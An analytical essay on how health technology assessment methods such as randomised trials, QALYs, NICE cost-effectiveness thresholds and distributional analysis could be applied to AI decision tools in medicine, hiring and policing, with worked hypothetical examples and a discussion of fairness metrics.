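Most trials assume that treating one person does not change what happens to another. This is reasonable for a drug like donanemab, but less so for a tool that advises a judge on hundreds of cases, because what she sees in one case can affect how she decides the next.

The Public Safety Assessment is a score that estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, researchers had the score calculated for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even. Showing the judge the score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

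Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this kind of design can give a misleading answer. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may give it little weight to treat all defendants consistently. In their model, when the tool disagrees with the judge, she follows it with probability *b* + *as*, where *b* is her starting willingness to follow it, *s* is the share of her past cases that came with a score, and *a* is how strongly that exposure affects her.

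Suppose the tool recommends detention at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the judge would choose alone, *b* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.4. If she sees the score in half of her cases, she follows it with probability 0.5, and the trial's estimated effect is 10 percentage points. If she sees it in every case, as she would after full adoption, the probability rises to 0.7 and the effect to 14 points.

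A trial that shows a judge only half of the tool's high-risk warnings could also overstate the effect of full adoption, because she may stop responding to warnings when she sees too many. She may also lose trust in the tool after seeing it make mistakes.

Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data in a simulation. Changing how they assigned scores to simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because they assumed that judges adapt in these ways, the simulation shows only how much the design could matter. The original researchers had tested whether one case affected another and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not detect the influence they have in mind, because it varied the order of the cases but not the overall share with scores.

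Their remedy is to randomise decision-makers as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This requires a much larger trial. Suppose 20 judges decide 100 cases each, and differences between judges account for 5% of the variation in decisions. The trial would need about six times as many cases as one that randomises cases independently, according to the standard formula, 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05. Its 2,000 cases would therefore provide only about as much information as 340 independently randomised cases.

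Decisions also affect which outcomes evaluators can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and an employer does not see how rejected applicants would have done the job. A randomised trial can still compare total offences or missed court dates between groups, but it cannot show whether a particular detained defendant would have offended if released.

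In 2022, Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of AI in health care and found that most included no analysis of the models' errors. A trial without that analysis may show that patients did better on average, but not which patients the tool failed or whether an update would fix the fault. Liu and colleagues also note that clinicians may pay more attention to a tool during a trial than in routine work.

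### Designs that could work outside medicine

An employer or a police force is unlikely to run anything on the scale of MASAI, but several simpler designs are within reach.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the tool makes predictions that nobody uses | Accuracy on local data, and how often the tool disagrees with staff | Does not show how staff would respond |
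| Randomising sites or teams | Effect on decisions and outcomes when staff use the tool in every case | Needs many sites |
| Staggered roll-out: sites start using the tool in random order | Effect on decisions and outcomes, both within and between sites | Other changes over time, including software updates, can distort the result |
| Comparing people just above and below a cut-off score | Effect of being flagged, for people near the cut-off | Does not apply to people far from the cut-off |

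Shadow running is the cheapest option. NICE already suggests it, under the name "silent mode", for AI tools whose performance may depend on local conditions. In hiring, the software would score every applicant while recruiters made their choices without seeing the scores. The employer would not know how the rejected applicants would have performed unless it hired some of them at random. A police force could record facial recognition matches without stopping anyone, but it would need volunteers in the crowd to know which matches were correct.

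A staggered roll-out suits organisations that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once. Sánchez includes one such trial, in acute stroke care at four centres. Every site eventually gets the tool, which makes it easier to recruit managers but may make it harder to withdraw the tool if it does not work. The supplier would have to keep the software unchanged throughout the trial, or at least record each update, so that researchers did not mistake the effect of a new version for the effect of experience with the tool.

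Randomising sites is the best way to allow for staff who adapt to a tool, but few organisations are large enough to do it. England and Wales have only 43 territorial police forces, so a trial would probably have to randomise stations or teams, and officers who moved between them would make the comparison less clear. A retailer with hundreds of branches could run its own trial of hiring software. Smaller employers would need to pool their results, most likely through the supplier, which has the clients and the data but also a stake in the result. An appraisal body could reduce that conflict of interest by requiring the supplier to register the main outcome and analysis plan in advance and to let independent researchers do the analysis.

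## Measuring benefit against cost

Even when a trial shows that an AI tool helps patients, a committee deciding whether the NHS should pay for it has to compare it with very different uses of the money, such as hip operations or cancer drugs. NICE makes these comparisons in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which put length and quality of life on one scale. One QALY is a year in full health, death counts as 0, and a year at half of full quality counts as 0.5. A treatment that gives someone four extra years at a quality of 0.5 therefore adds two QALYs, and so does one that raises quality from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years.

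The quality weights usually come from a questionnaire called EQ-5D. Patients rate their own mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Analysts convert the answers into a single number using a "value set", which NICE says comes from asking the general public how good or bad different states of health would be. NICE is preparing to adopt a new value set, so the number of QALYs it assigns to a treatment may change even if the treatment's effects stay the same.

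### From a ratio to a net benefit

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a technology divided by the extra health it produces, both measured against the comparator. A hypothetical AI tool that costs the NHS an extra £2 million a year and produces 100 extra QALYs a year has a ratio of £20,000 per QALY. The committee compares this ratio with a threshold, the most a payer will normally spend to gain one QALY. If the threshold is £25,000, the tool is good value.

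Analysts can also put the threshold into the sum and calculate a net benefit, in money or in health:

- **Net monetary benefit** = threshold × QALYs gained − extra cost = (£25,000 × 100) − £2,000,000 = £500,000.
- **Net health benefit** = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold) = 100 − (£2,000,000 ÷ £25,000) = 100 − 80 = 20 QALYs.

The 80 QALYs are the health that £2 million would have produced elsewhere in the NHS, if every £25,000 spent there gains one QALY. The £500,000 net benefit is the amount by which the value of the health gained exceeds the £2 million spent. It is not cash, and the NHS still has £2 million less to spend on other things.

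Net benefit avoids some problems with the ratio. Suppose a second tool saves £2 million a year but patients lose 100 QALYs. Its ratio is also £20,000, because the two minus signs cancel, but its net monetary benefit is minus £500,000. The ratio also doesn't reflect scale. A tool that adds one QALY for £20,000 has the same ratio as the first tool but a net health benefit of only 0.2 QALYs.

### What the threshold stands for

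Since April 2026 NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in technology appraisals. Ministers raised it from the previous range of £20,000 to £30,000. NICE says the change does not yet apply to its other guidance on health and digital technologies, which covers most AI tools. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, argues in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that one threshold should apply to every type of technology. Otherwise the NHS would pay more for a year of healthy life from a drug than for the same year from software.

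In principle the threshold should reflect opportunity cost, the health lost elsewhere. Neither of NICE's ranges is based on it. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, trace the old range to the judgement of NICE's founders, before anyone had estimated what the NHS gained from extra spending. They say the government offered no evidence that opportunity cost had risen when it announced the new range.

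The best-known estimate comes from Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. They compared local health bodies, then called primary care trusts, which spent different amounts on each of 23 groups of diseases. They estimated how strongly higher spending was associated with lower mortality from those diseases, then converted the deaths avoided into life years and QALYs. Their central figure was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008. They estimated a 0.89 probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 0.97 probability that it was below £30,000.

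The study relied on many assumptions to convert deaths into QALYs. OHE (2015) pointed out that it had no QALY data, and that mortality data existed for only 11 of the 23 disease groups and were of good quality for only four. The researchers also compared different areas at one point in time instead of following each area as its budget changed. An earlier version of the study, with a slightly different assumption, had produced an estimate of £18,317 per QALY.

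Claxton, Lomas and colleagues answer a later round of similar criticism in *Sampson and Cookson's commentary*. They argue that counting only the measured deaths assumes that health spending does nothing for quality of life or for diseases that rarely kill. Clinical and policy experts the researchers questioned thought the assumptions, if anything, understated how much health the spending produces. Estimates covering 14 years have also been consistent, and the group now sometimes uses a figure as low as £8,000 per QALY. The question isn't settled, because critics have found plausible assumptions that would put the cost of a QALY inside NICE's old range, but most of the direct evidence points to a figure below £20,000.

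The Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 per QALY in its own impact assessments. At that figure, the hypothetical tool's £2 million would have produced 133 QALYs elsewhere, so adopting it would lose 33 QALYs overall. Only the estimate of what the rest of the NHS can do with the money has changed.

### Twenty years of new drugs

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health*, applied the figure of £15,000 per QALY to drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They took the extra cost and QALYs per patient from the documents of 339 appraisals, covering 183 drugs, and estimated the number of patients from sales data. They estimated that 19.8 million patients gained 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. Spending that money on existing NHS services would have produced an estimated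 5 million QALYs, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million. Cancer drugs accounted for much of the loss, while drugs against infections produced a net gain.

The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average (£75.1 billion divided by 3.75 million), the same as the invented tool. Whether they did more good than harm therefore depends almost entirely on whether the NHS could have gained a QALY elsewhere for less than £20,000. When Naci and colleagues assumed that gaining a QALY elsewhere would cost £30,000 instead of £15,000, the net effect became positive.

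Chris Sampson, an economist at the Office of Health Economics, criticized the study in AHE Blog's *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (2025). He argues that the researchers observed NICE approving drugs and doctors prescribing them, but never the NHS cutting anything to pay for them. He adds that the £15,000 figure comes from regional differences in total spending, not from what managers do after a NICE approval. Jordan, writing for the drug industry's trade association in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, replies that disinvestment does not usually happen, and that companies paid back £6.5 billion in rebates between 2019 and 2023. Naci and colleagues had left rebates out, saying they were fairly low for most of the period.

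Sampson is right that nobody has directly observed the displacement, and the loss of 1.25 million QALYs is best read as a calculation that assumes the £15,000 figure is correct. But the money spent on the drugs could have paid for other care. As Claxton, Lomas and colleagues note, this would be true even if the government had raised the NHS budget to pay for the drugs. Daniel Howdon, a health economist at Leeds who has worked with one of the study's authors, adds in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at population health displacement versus benefits* that the patients who receive a new drug are easy to identify, whereas those who miss out on other care are not, although their loss is just as real.

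Opportunity cost is easy to misuse, as a dispute in 2026 shows. In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated that higher spending on new medicines would lead to about 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this estimate counts the health lost elsewhere but none of the health gained from the medicines, which is a good point. Its authors tested the method on recent pay rises for resident doctors in England and got 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a figure they do not believe. Their calculation implies that opportunity cost applies to any NHS spending, including a hospital's purchase of AI software that NICE has never assessed.

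### Costs that an AI appraisal can miss

The £2 million in the example is reliable only if the list of costs behind it is complete. Hill and colleagues warn that the licence fee rarely covers the full cost of running an AI system. A hospital also has to connect the tool to its records, train staff, check for falling accuracy, audit the output, manage cybersecurity and test updates. Much of this work recurs every year and grows as more departments use the tool. Suppliers often charge by user or by volume, so the fee can rise too.

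Claimed savings in staff time need particular care. If a tool saves each of 500 clinicians six minutes a day, the total is 50 hours a day, but the hospital cannot employ fewer people or open an extra clinic with time saved in such small pieces. The saved time is valuable if staff use it to see more patients or go home less exhausted, and an appraisal should look for evidence that they do. The same applies to the reading time that radiologists saved in the MASAI trial. A screening service short of radiologists could use that time at once, but elsewhere the benefit is less certain.

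AI can also create demand. A tool that flags more possible disease leads to more scans, referrals and follow-up, and some patients stay under surveillance for years. In the invented example, suppose the company had left out £300,000 a year for integration and monitoring, counted £400,000 of saved staff time that nobody could use, and ignored £300,000 of follow-up tests. The table adds these one at a time, with a threshold of £25,000.

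| Costs included | Extra cost | Cost per QALY | Net monetary benefit | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's estimate | £2.0 million | £20,000 | £500,000 | 20 QALYs |
| Plus integration and monitoring | £2.3 million | £23,000 | £200,000 | 8 QALYs |
| Minus the unusable staff time | £2.7 million | £27,000 | −£200,000 | −8 QALYs |
| Plus follow-up tests | £3.0 million | £30,000 | −£500,000 | −20 QALYs |

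The last row understates the tool's value if the follow-up tests find disease early enough to help, because QALYs should then rise as well. Costs will also differ between hospitals. Hill and colleagues expect that a tool could be good value for a hospital with modern records and a capable digital team but not for a less well-equipped one, and an average would hide this difference.

Published studies often leave out the details a committee needs to make such corrections. CHEERS-AI, a 2024 reporting checklist, addresses this by extending CHEERS, the general checklist for economic evaluations in health. It came out of an EU-funded project on modernising HTA. According to pharmaphorum's *NICE trumpets new standard for health AI evaluations*, the additions cover how much autonomy the user keeps, how the AI learns over time and how its developers built it, including the training data. Researchers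 who followed the checklist when studying the invented tool would have to report whether a clinician makes the final decision, which affects both the staff time and the number of follow-up tests.

CHEERS-AI improves what researchers report, but a study can report every item and still use poor data or an optimistic guess about savings. The checklist would transfer to hiring and policing more easily than most of HTA, because it requires disclosure and does not depend on how anyone values the outcomes.

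### Objections to the QALY

Many disability campaigners argue that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives. Suppose a drug costs £180,000 and extends life by ten years. For patients who are otherwise in full health, it adds ten QALYs, at £18,000 per QALY. For patients with a permanent disability with a value of 0.6 in the value set, it adds six QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY. If the threshold were £25,000 per QALY, a committee that considered only cost per QALY would fund the drug for the first group but not the second.

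The usual reply is that NICE appraises a treatment for everyone with a given condition and does not rank individuals, so a disabled person with cancer gets the same recommendation as anyone else with that cancer. QALYs can also favour disabled people, because raising someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds two QALYs, while a person already in full health cannot gain this way. These replies are weaker when the disability is part of the condition being treated, as in a muscle-wasting disease. A drug that prolongs life without restoring function will then look like poor value because the patients are disabled.

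Congress responded to this objection by barring Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, from using cost per QALY as a cut-off for coverage. Some American analysts now also report a measure that counts each added year of life equally for all patients. This removes the bias in the example above, but it doesn't count any improvement a drug makes to the quality of those added years.

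AI weakens the first reply, because a hospital could build a system that ranks individual patients on a waiting list by the QALYs each is estimated to gain. Disabled patients who needed life-extending treatment would tend to rank lower. The QALY is much easier to defend for choosing between treatments than for choosing between people.

Another objection concerns who supplies the weights. Members of the public imagine what an illness would be like, and people who live with a condition often rate their lives more highly than outsiders do. Using the patients' ratings, which might seem fairer, would make extending their lives look more valuable but curing them look less so. If patients rate a condition at 0.8 and the public at 0.6, a cure adds 0.2 a year by the patients' rating instead of 0.4.

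The measure is also narrow. EQ-5D has no question on whether patients understood a decision about them, or whether they mind that software made it. Jordan argues that strict cost-effectiveness rules would not support many routine services, such as maternity care and help for people with impaired sight. NICE committees can consider such matters alongside the ratio, but there is no agreed way to convert them into QALYs.

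### What could replace the QALY in hiring or policing

Without a common unit like the QALY, an appraisal body would have to choose among less settled methods. Suppose an employer buys software to rank applicants. Each year, the employer saves £200,000 after paying the supplier, but an additional 400 suitable applicants miss an interview.

Cost-benefit analysis expresses every effect in money, including effects on health. The Treasury's Green Book, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, values a QALY at £70,000, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. Claxton, Lomas and colleagues stress that this is a different quantity from the £15,000 it costs the NHS to produce one. In hiring, an analyst would have to put a price on a missed interview. If the analyst asked applicants what they would pay to avoid one, the poorest would tend to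 name the lowest figures, although they may need the job most. A monetary total can also miss unfairness altogether, because someone else usually gets the job and their gain cancels much of the rejected applicant's loss.

Wellbeing measures are based on how satisfied people are with their lives. The Treasury recognises a unit called the WELLBY, a change of one point on a ten-point life satisfaction scale for one person for one year, and valued it at about £13,000 in its 2021 guidance. If each of the 400 applicants lost half a point for a month, the total loss would be about 17 WELLBYs, or about £217,000, and the software would narrowly fail. If the effect lasted three weeks, the loss would be £150,000 and the software would pass. Few employers could measure an effect that small or brief. A person's life satisfaction may also barely change if they never discover that they were wronged.

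In multi-criteria analysis, a panel scores each option on several criteria and then weights the scores. Suppose the software gets 80 for efficiency and 40 for treatment of applicants, and the existing process gets 40 and 70. With equal weights, the software scores higher, 60 to 55. If the panel gives 60% of the weight to treatment of applicants, the existing process scores higher, 58 to 56. The method makes the panel's priorities visible, but the result depends on the weights, and the panel has no natural basis for choosing them. If the panel keeps the scores separate, it avoids an arbitrary total and makes the trade-off by discussion.

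The plainest option is a table that lists each consequence in its own units and says who bears it.

| Consequence in a year | Change | Who bears it | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of recruitment | £200,000 lower | Employer | Good: invoices and payroll |
| Suitable applicants who miss an interview | 400 more | Applicants | Fair: experts re-read a sample of rejected applications |
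| Time to a decision | 9 days shorter | Employer and applicants | Good: recruitment records |
| Performance of the people hired | No clear change | Employer | Weak: few hires so far |

Sometimes such a table is enough. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, tested a system that helps Sierra Leone's government distribute medicines among clinics. Patients' use of the medicines rose by an estimated 19% in the five districts that tried it, and the system runs on a server that costs $30 a month. Even after counting the work of building the system and training staff, a committee would hardly need to convert the benefit into QALYs.

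The comparison is harder when one side gains and the other loses, as in the hiring example, but the table can still narrow the disagreement. Dividing £200,000 by 400 gives £500, so the committee could ask whether sparing one suitable applicant a wrongful rejection is worth £500 of the employer's money, leaving aside the faster decisions. People will disagree about that, but it is easier to discuss than whether the software is good or bad. For policing, an analyst could likewise compare the extra crimes solved with the extra innocent people stopped, although some people would refuse to name any acceptable rate. The table looks like the best starting point for both fields, with money values added where a real price exists.

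### One payer and one budget

The threshold makes sense in health largely because the NHS pays for the tool, has less to spend on other care as a result, and is responsible for both groups of patients. A committee can therefore compare gains and losses in the same unit, and can use what the NHS actually achieves to estimate how much health its money buys. A single large buyer can also use the result to negotiate. If £15,000 is the right figure, the supplier of the hypothetical tool would have to cut its price by £500,000 a year for the NHS to break even. Naci and colleagues calculate that the extra costs of new drugs would have had to be a median of 42% lower for the drugs to improve population health.

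Even in health, the single budget is partly a simplification. Cross and colleagues estimate that every £1 billion the NHS diverts to new medicines adds £118 million to the cost of adult social care, which local councils pay for. But most of the losses fall on people the NHS is supposed to serve.

An employer's budget has no such connection to the people its software rejects, so its accounts don't include the losses of the 400 applicants in the hiring example. The employer has no reason to pay for a more careful system unless poor hiring hurts the business, the law requires it or applicants find out. An appraisal body could count the applicants' losses, but it couldn't derive a threshold from the employer's budget, because that budget isn't meant to benefit them. The body would have to choose and defend its own rate of exchange between money and the applicants' losses.

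A police force is closer to the NHS because it has a fixed public budget. Money it spends on facial recognition cannot go to detectives, so it is fair to compare the technology with other ways to reduce crime. However, there is no accepted figure for what the last £1 million of police spending achieves. Wrongful stops also harm the people stopped, and the force does not pay for that harm unless they sue and win.

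## Who gains, who loses, and what may not be traded

Net health benefit adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. The hypothetical AI tool that costs £2 million a year leaves the population 20 QALYs better off, and that total would be the same whether the QALYs went to the richest patients in England or the poorest. NICE committees also weight every QALY equally by default, but they can depart from this in some circumstances.

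### Equality checks and extra weight for severe illness

During an appraisal, NICE completes an equality impact assessment, which records whether anyone has raised equality issues, whether the recommendation would make it harder for a particular group to get treatment, whether it could harm disabled people because of their disability, and what the committee could do to remove any barriers. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* (2025) for a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease notes that the disease mainly affects people of African or African-Caribbean background, and that patients are more likely to be poor. The committee responded by accepting a higher cost per QALY than its usual maximum.

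This allowance was not enough to secure routine funding. According to NICE's *Final draft guidance consultation* (2025), some of the most likely estimates of cost per QALY were still too high after it was applied, and all of them were very uncertain. NICE instead agreed to temporary funding while researchers collect more evidence. The equality form required the committee to consider who has the disease, but included no method for deciding how much more to pay.

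Severity of illness is the only factor to which NICE attaches a fixed numerical weight (Wailoo, 2024, *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*). Analysts work out how many QALYs patients on current treatment will lose over the rest of their lives, compared with other people of the same age and sex. If patients lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of those they could have expected, the committee can multiply the gains from a new treatment by 1.2. The multiplier rises to 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs, or 95%.

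Wailoo gives the example of patients aged 20 who would otherwise live in full health to 80, but whose disease halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35. NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which cuts the loss to about 13 QALYs. The weight is therefore only 1.2, although a loss of 35 would seem to qualify easily for the higher weight.

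In 2022 these weights replaced an older rule that favoured treatments at the end of life, as Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues recount in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*. They apply only to the patients who receive the new treatment. Suppose a drug gives severely ill patients 60 QALYs, but paying for it means other patients lose 80. With a weight of 1.7 the gain counts as 102, so the drug passes even though the population loses 20 QALYs. NICE accepts such results on ethical grounds, and asks for the net benefit both with and without the weight. But some of the patients who lose out may be just as ill, and their losses get no extra weight because nobody knows who they are.

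### Dividing the gains and losses between groups

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) deals with both sides of the account. Analysts usually divide the population into fifths according to how deprived their local areas are, and then take these steps:

1. They estimate how healthy each group already is. In England, people in the most deprived fifth can expect 63.21 quality-adjusted years of life from birth, and those in the least deprived fifth 75.00, according to figures in *Synthesized economic evidence on the cost-effectiveness of screening familial hypercholesterolemia*.
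2. They estimate each group's gain from the technology, which depends on how many people have the condition, how many use the technology and how much it helps them.
3. They divide the opportunity cost between the groups.
4. They subtract each group's loss from its gain.
5. They may then give extra weight to the health of worse-off groups and recalculate the total.

The invented tool produces 100 QALYs and displaces 80. Suppose 80 of the 100 go to the better-off half of the population and 20 to the worse-off half, perhaps because hospitals in richer areas adopt the tool first. If the two halves share the 80 lost QALYs equally, each loses 40. The better-off half then has a net gain of 40 QALYs and the worse-off half a net loss of 20. The total still rises by 20, so an ordinary appraisal would approve the tool.

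If a QALY to the worse-off half counts *w* times as much as one to the better-off half, the weighted total is 40 − 20*w*, so the tool fails when *w* is greater than 2. The weight must apply to losses as well as gains. If a committee doubled only the 20 QALYs the worse-off gain, it would calculate a total of 80 + 40 − 80 = 40, and the weight would make it more likely to approve a tool that harms the people the weight is meant to protect.

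The losses may not fall equally either. Under NICE's *Support document* on health inequalities, analysts first assume equal losses, then test a slight and a moderate gradient in which deprived groups lose more. The table applies those gradients to the tool, splitting the middle fifth evenly between the two halves.

| How the 80 lost QALYs fall | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Weight above which the tool fails |
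|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | +40 | −20 | 2.0 |
| Slight gradient | +42.4 | −22.4 | 1.9 |
| Moderate gradient | +44.8 | −24.8 | 1.8 |

A real programme shows a similar pattern. England invites men to a single ultrasound scan in the year they turn 65, to look for a dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. In *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm*, Premji, Walker and colleagues (2025) simulated five million men, a million from each fifth of the population ranked by deprivation, and compared each man with an identical man who was not invited. They used records of about two million men to estimate how attendance and other steps in the process varied with deprivation. Attendance was 67% in the most deprived fifth and 83% in the least deprived.

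After subtracting the health lost elsewhere, Premji and colleagues found that the screening programme gained 317 QALYs overall but that the most deprived fifth lost 106. That fifth contains only 17% of the eligible men but bears 26% of the opportunity cost, so it loses overall even though the swelling being screened for is about twice as common in the poorest areas as in the richest. The researchers attribute the loss to differences in the need for screening, so better attendance alone might not remove it.

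They nevertheless judged screening the better policy, because it raised the equally distributed equivalent health of the population. This is the level of health that would be as good, if everyone had it, as the actual unequal distribution. If half of a population can expect 63 healthy years and the other half 75, the average is 69, but people who dislike inequality might be just as content with 68 for everyone. The result used current estimates of how much the English public dislikes health inequality. A simpler check gives equal weight to QALYs in the other four fifths of the population, who gain 423 in total. A QALY lost by the most deprived fifth would have to count about four times as much as one gained by the others for the programme to fail this check.

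The result also depends on how large the analysts assume the opportunity cost is and who they assume bears it. Premji and colleagues assumed that the NHS produces a QALY for every £13,000 it spends. An analyst who used £25,000 and spread the losses equally, as NICE's method allows, would assign the most deprived fifth a loss from displaced care only 40% as large. The programme might then appear to benefit that group.

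Sometimes a different design can reduce inequality more but produce a smaller total benefit. *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* describes a comparison of reminders for bowel cancer screening. Sending them to targeted groups reduced inequality more than sending them to everyone, but produced a smaller total gain in health.

### What NICE does with the results

NICE's May 2025 guidance on DCEA lets a company submit an analysis as supporting evidence if there is clear evidence of a significant burden of inequality among the patients concerned. If the effect on inequality is substantial, the committee can be flexible about the threshold, but it must consider the opportunity cost and give its reasons. It cannot use these grounds to recommend a treatment only for deprived patients. The manual extract in NICE's *Modular update* bars results that weight anyone's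 costs or benefits by their social characteristics. A committee could therefore see that the invented tool gains 40 QALYs for one half and loses 20 for the other, but not a total that counted the losses double.

Several respondents to NICE's consultation questioned this decision. Any weight is open to dispute, and a committee that discusses the trade-off instead can consider the quality of the evidence. But an unweighted total also rests on a value judgement, that a QALY counts the same whether it goes to a person who can expect 63 healthy years or to one who can expect 75. Stating the weight at which a decision would change, as in the table, would let a committee debate that judgement without adopting an official weight.

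Companies have seldom used the method, which is unsurprising because NICE intended it for exceptional cases. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) identifies only two submissions using it that committees had considered by July 2026. For a cervical cancer drug, the committee found weaknesses in the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality. For a biliary tract cancer drug, it judged the effect negligible.

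Most AI tools would get even less scrutiny. In its programme for devices and digital technologies, NICE does not ask its outside assessors to carry out DCEA, and it does not yet apply the severity weights. A company can submit its own analysis, but the supplier of the hypothetical tool would have little reason to volunteer evidence that it leaves poorer patients worse off. NICE also assumes equal uptake unless there is evidence otherwise, and its recommendations cannot correct differences in uptake. Where hospitals buy AI individually, those differences could account for much of the inequality.

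### Error rates and selection rates

Research on algorithmic fairness usually starts with the people a system scores rather than the whole population. One test compares selection rates across groups, as in the American four-fifths rule for hiring. Another compares error rates, such as how often face-matching software misidentifies people of different races. A third is calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group.

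Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to predict which patients will miss an appointment. In group A, where many patients depend on an unreliable bus, 40% miss their appointments, compared with 20% in group B.

| | Group A (1,000 patients) | Group B (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
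| Share of high-risk patients who miss the appointment | 60% | 60% |
| Rated low risk | 400 | 800 |
| Share of low-risk patients who miss the appointment | 10% | 10% |
| Share of patients who attend but were rated high risk | 40% (240 of 600) | 10% (80 of 800) |
| Share of patients who miss the appointment but were rated low risk | 10% (40 of 400) | 40% (80 of 200) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since each rating corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But a reliable patient in group A is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as one in group B. More of group A is at high risk, so more of its patients get that rating. Four in ten of those ratings are wrong in either group, so group A gets more wrong ratings, and they fall on a smaller number of reliable patients.

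The hospital could bring group A's false-alarm rate down to 10% by rating only 150 of those 600 patients as high risk. But then about 36% of group A's low-rated patients would miss their appointments, against 10% of group B's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved more generally, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, that no score can satisfy all the conditions at once except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

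The choice between these measures should depend on what happens to the people the system flags. If the hospital phones high-risk patients to offer them a lift, a false alarm does little harm, and the missed patients in group B have more reason to complain. If the hospital gives their appointments to someone else, the false alarms in group A matter much more. Appraising one use at a time makes that distinction easier to draw, because the scope of each appraisal defines the action as well as the software.

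Selection rates can also differ between groups without any error or prejudice in the scoring. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that when a system serves the highest-ranked category first and gives everyone within a category the same chance, relative gaps between groups can become arbitrarily large as resources run short. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for housing support, with 60 of the first group and 30 of the second in the top category. If there are 45 places, 30% of the first group and 15% of the second get one. If there are 145 places, the figures are 80% and 65%. The gap is 15 percentage points both times, but the first group's chance is double the second's with 45 places and about 1.2 times the second's with 145. A budget cut could therefore change the result of a fairness audit without any change to the software. The new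 result would not show that the ranking was unjust, because the first group may well have greater need.

Fairness tests and DCEA can also give conflicting results. The invented tool could be equally accurate for rich and poor patients and still widen inequality, because of where hospitals install it and whose care they cut to pay for it. A tool with unequal error rates could reduce inequality if it brought specialist advice to clinics that had none. An appraisal needs both kinds of evidence and should report the errors before converting them into health or money.

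### An accurate score with the wrong target

Both methods can still miss an injustice if they measure the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the American algorithm that used health care costs as a proxy for need. At the score where a large hospital's patients were automatically put forward for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

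The harm came from choosing cost as the target, since Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients. Together with the developer, the researchers built a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score was 84% smaller, so much of the problem could be fixed without better prediction technology.

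An appraiser who checked the original score only against costs would have found it fair. The researchers discovered the disparity because they had separate records of patients' health, broken down by race. NICE usually groups people by deprivation, which might not have revealed the disparity, but it allows other groupings, including by ethnicity, if evidence supports them. For any scoring system, the scope should therefore name an outcome that matters to the people affected and that assessors can measure independently of the developer's target.

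### When a gain to others is no answer

Even a careful distributional analysis allows gains to some people to make up for losses to others. John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarianism treats the separate lives of different people as if they were one. For high-stakes AI, the objection runs as follows:

1. HTA judges a technology largely by its combined effects, so a large enough gain to some people can outweigh a loss to others.
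2. Some losses also wrong the person who suffers them. Examples are discrimination, punishment without a fair hearing, and surveillance without good reason.
3. Benefits to other people do not cancel such a wrong.
4. High-stakes AI can impose wrongs of this kind.
5. HTA could therefore recommend a use of AI that nobody should permit.

The first premise is broadly right. Committees consider more than the total, but giving extra weight to worse-off groups only increases the gain elsewhere that is needed to outweigh their loss. However high the weight, a big enough gain will still outweigh it.

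The second premise explains why the objection has less force against ordinary drug appraisals. When NICE recommends a cancer drug and a hospital then has less money for hip operations, a patient who waits longer for hers suffers a real loss. But she had no right to that share of the budget, as long as NICE and the hospital decided fairly, whereas an applicant rejected because of her race did have a right to different treatment.

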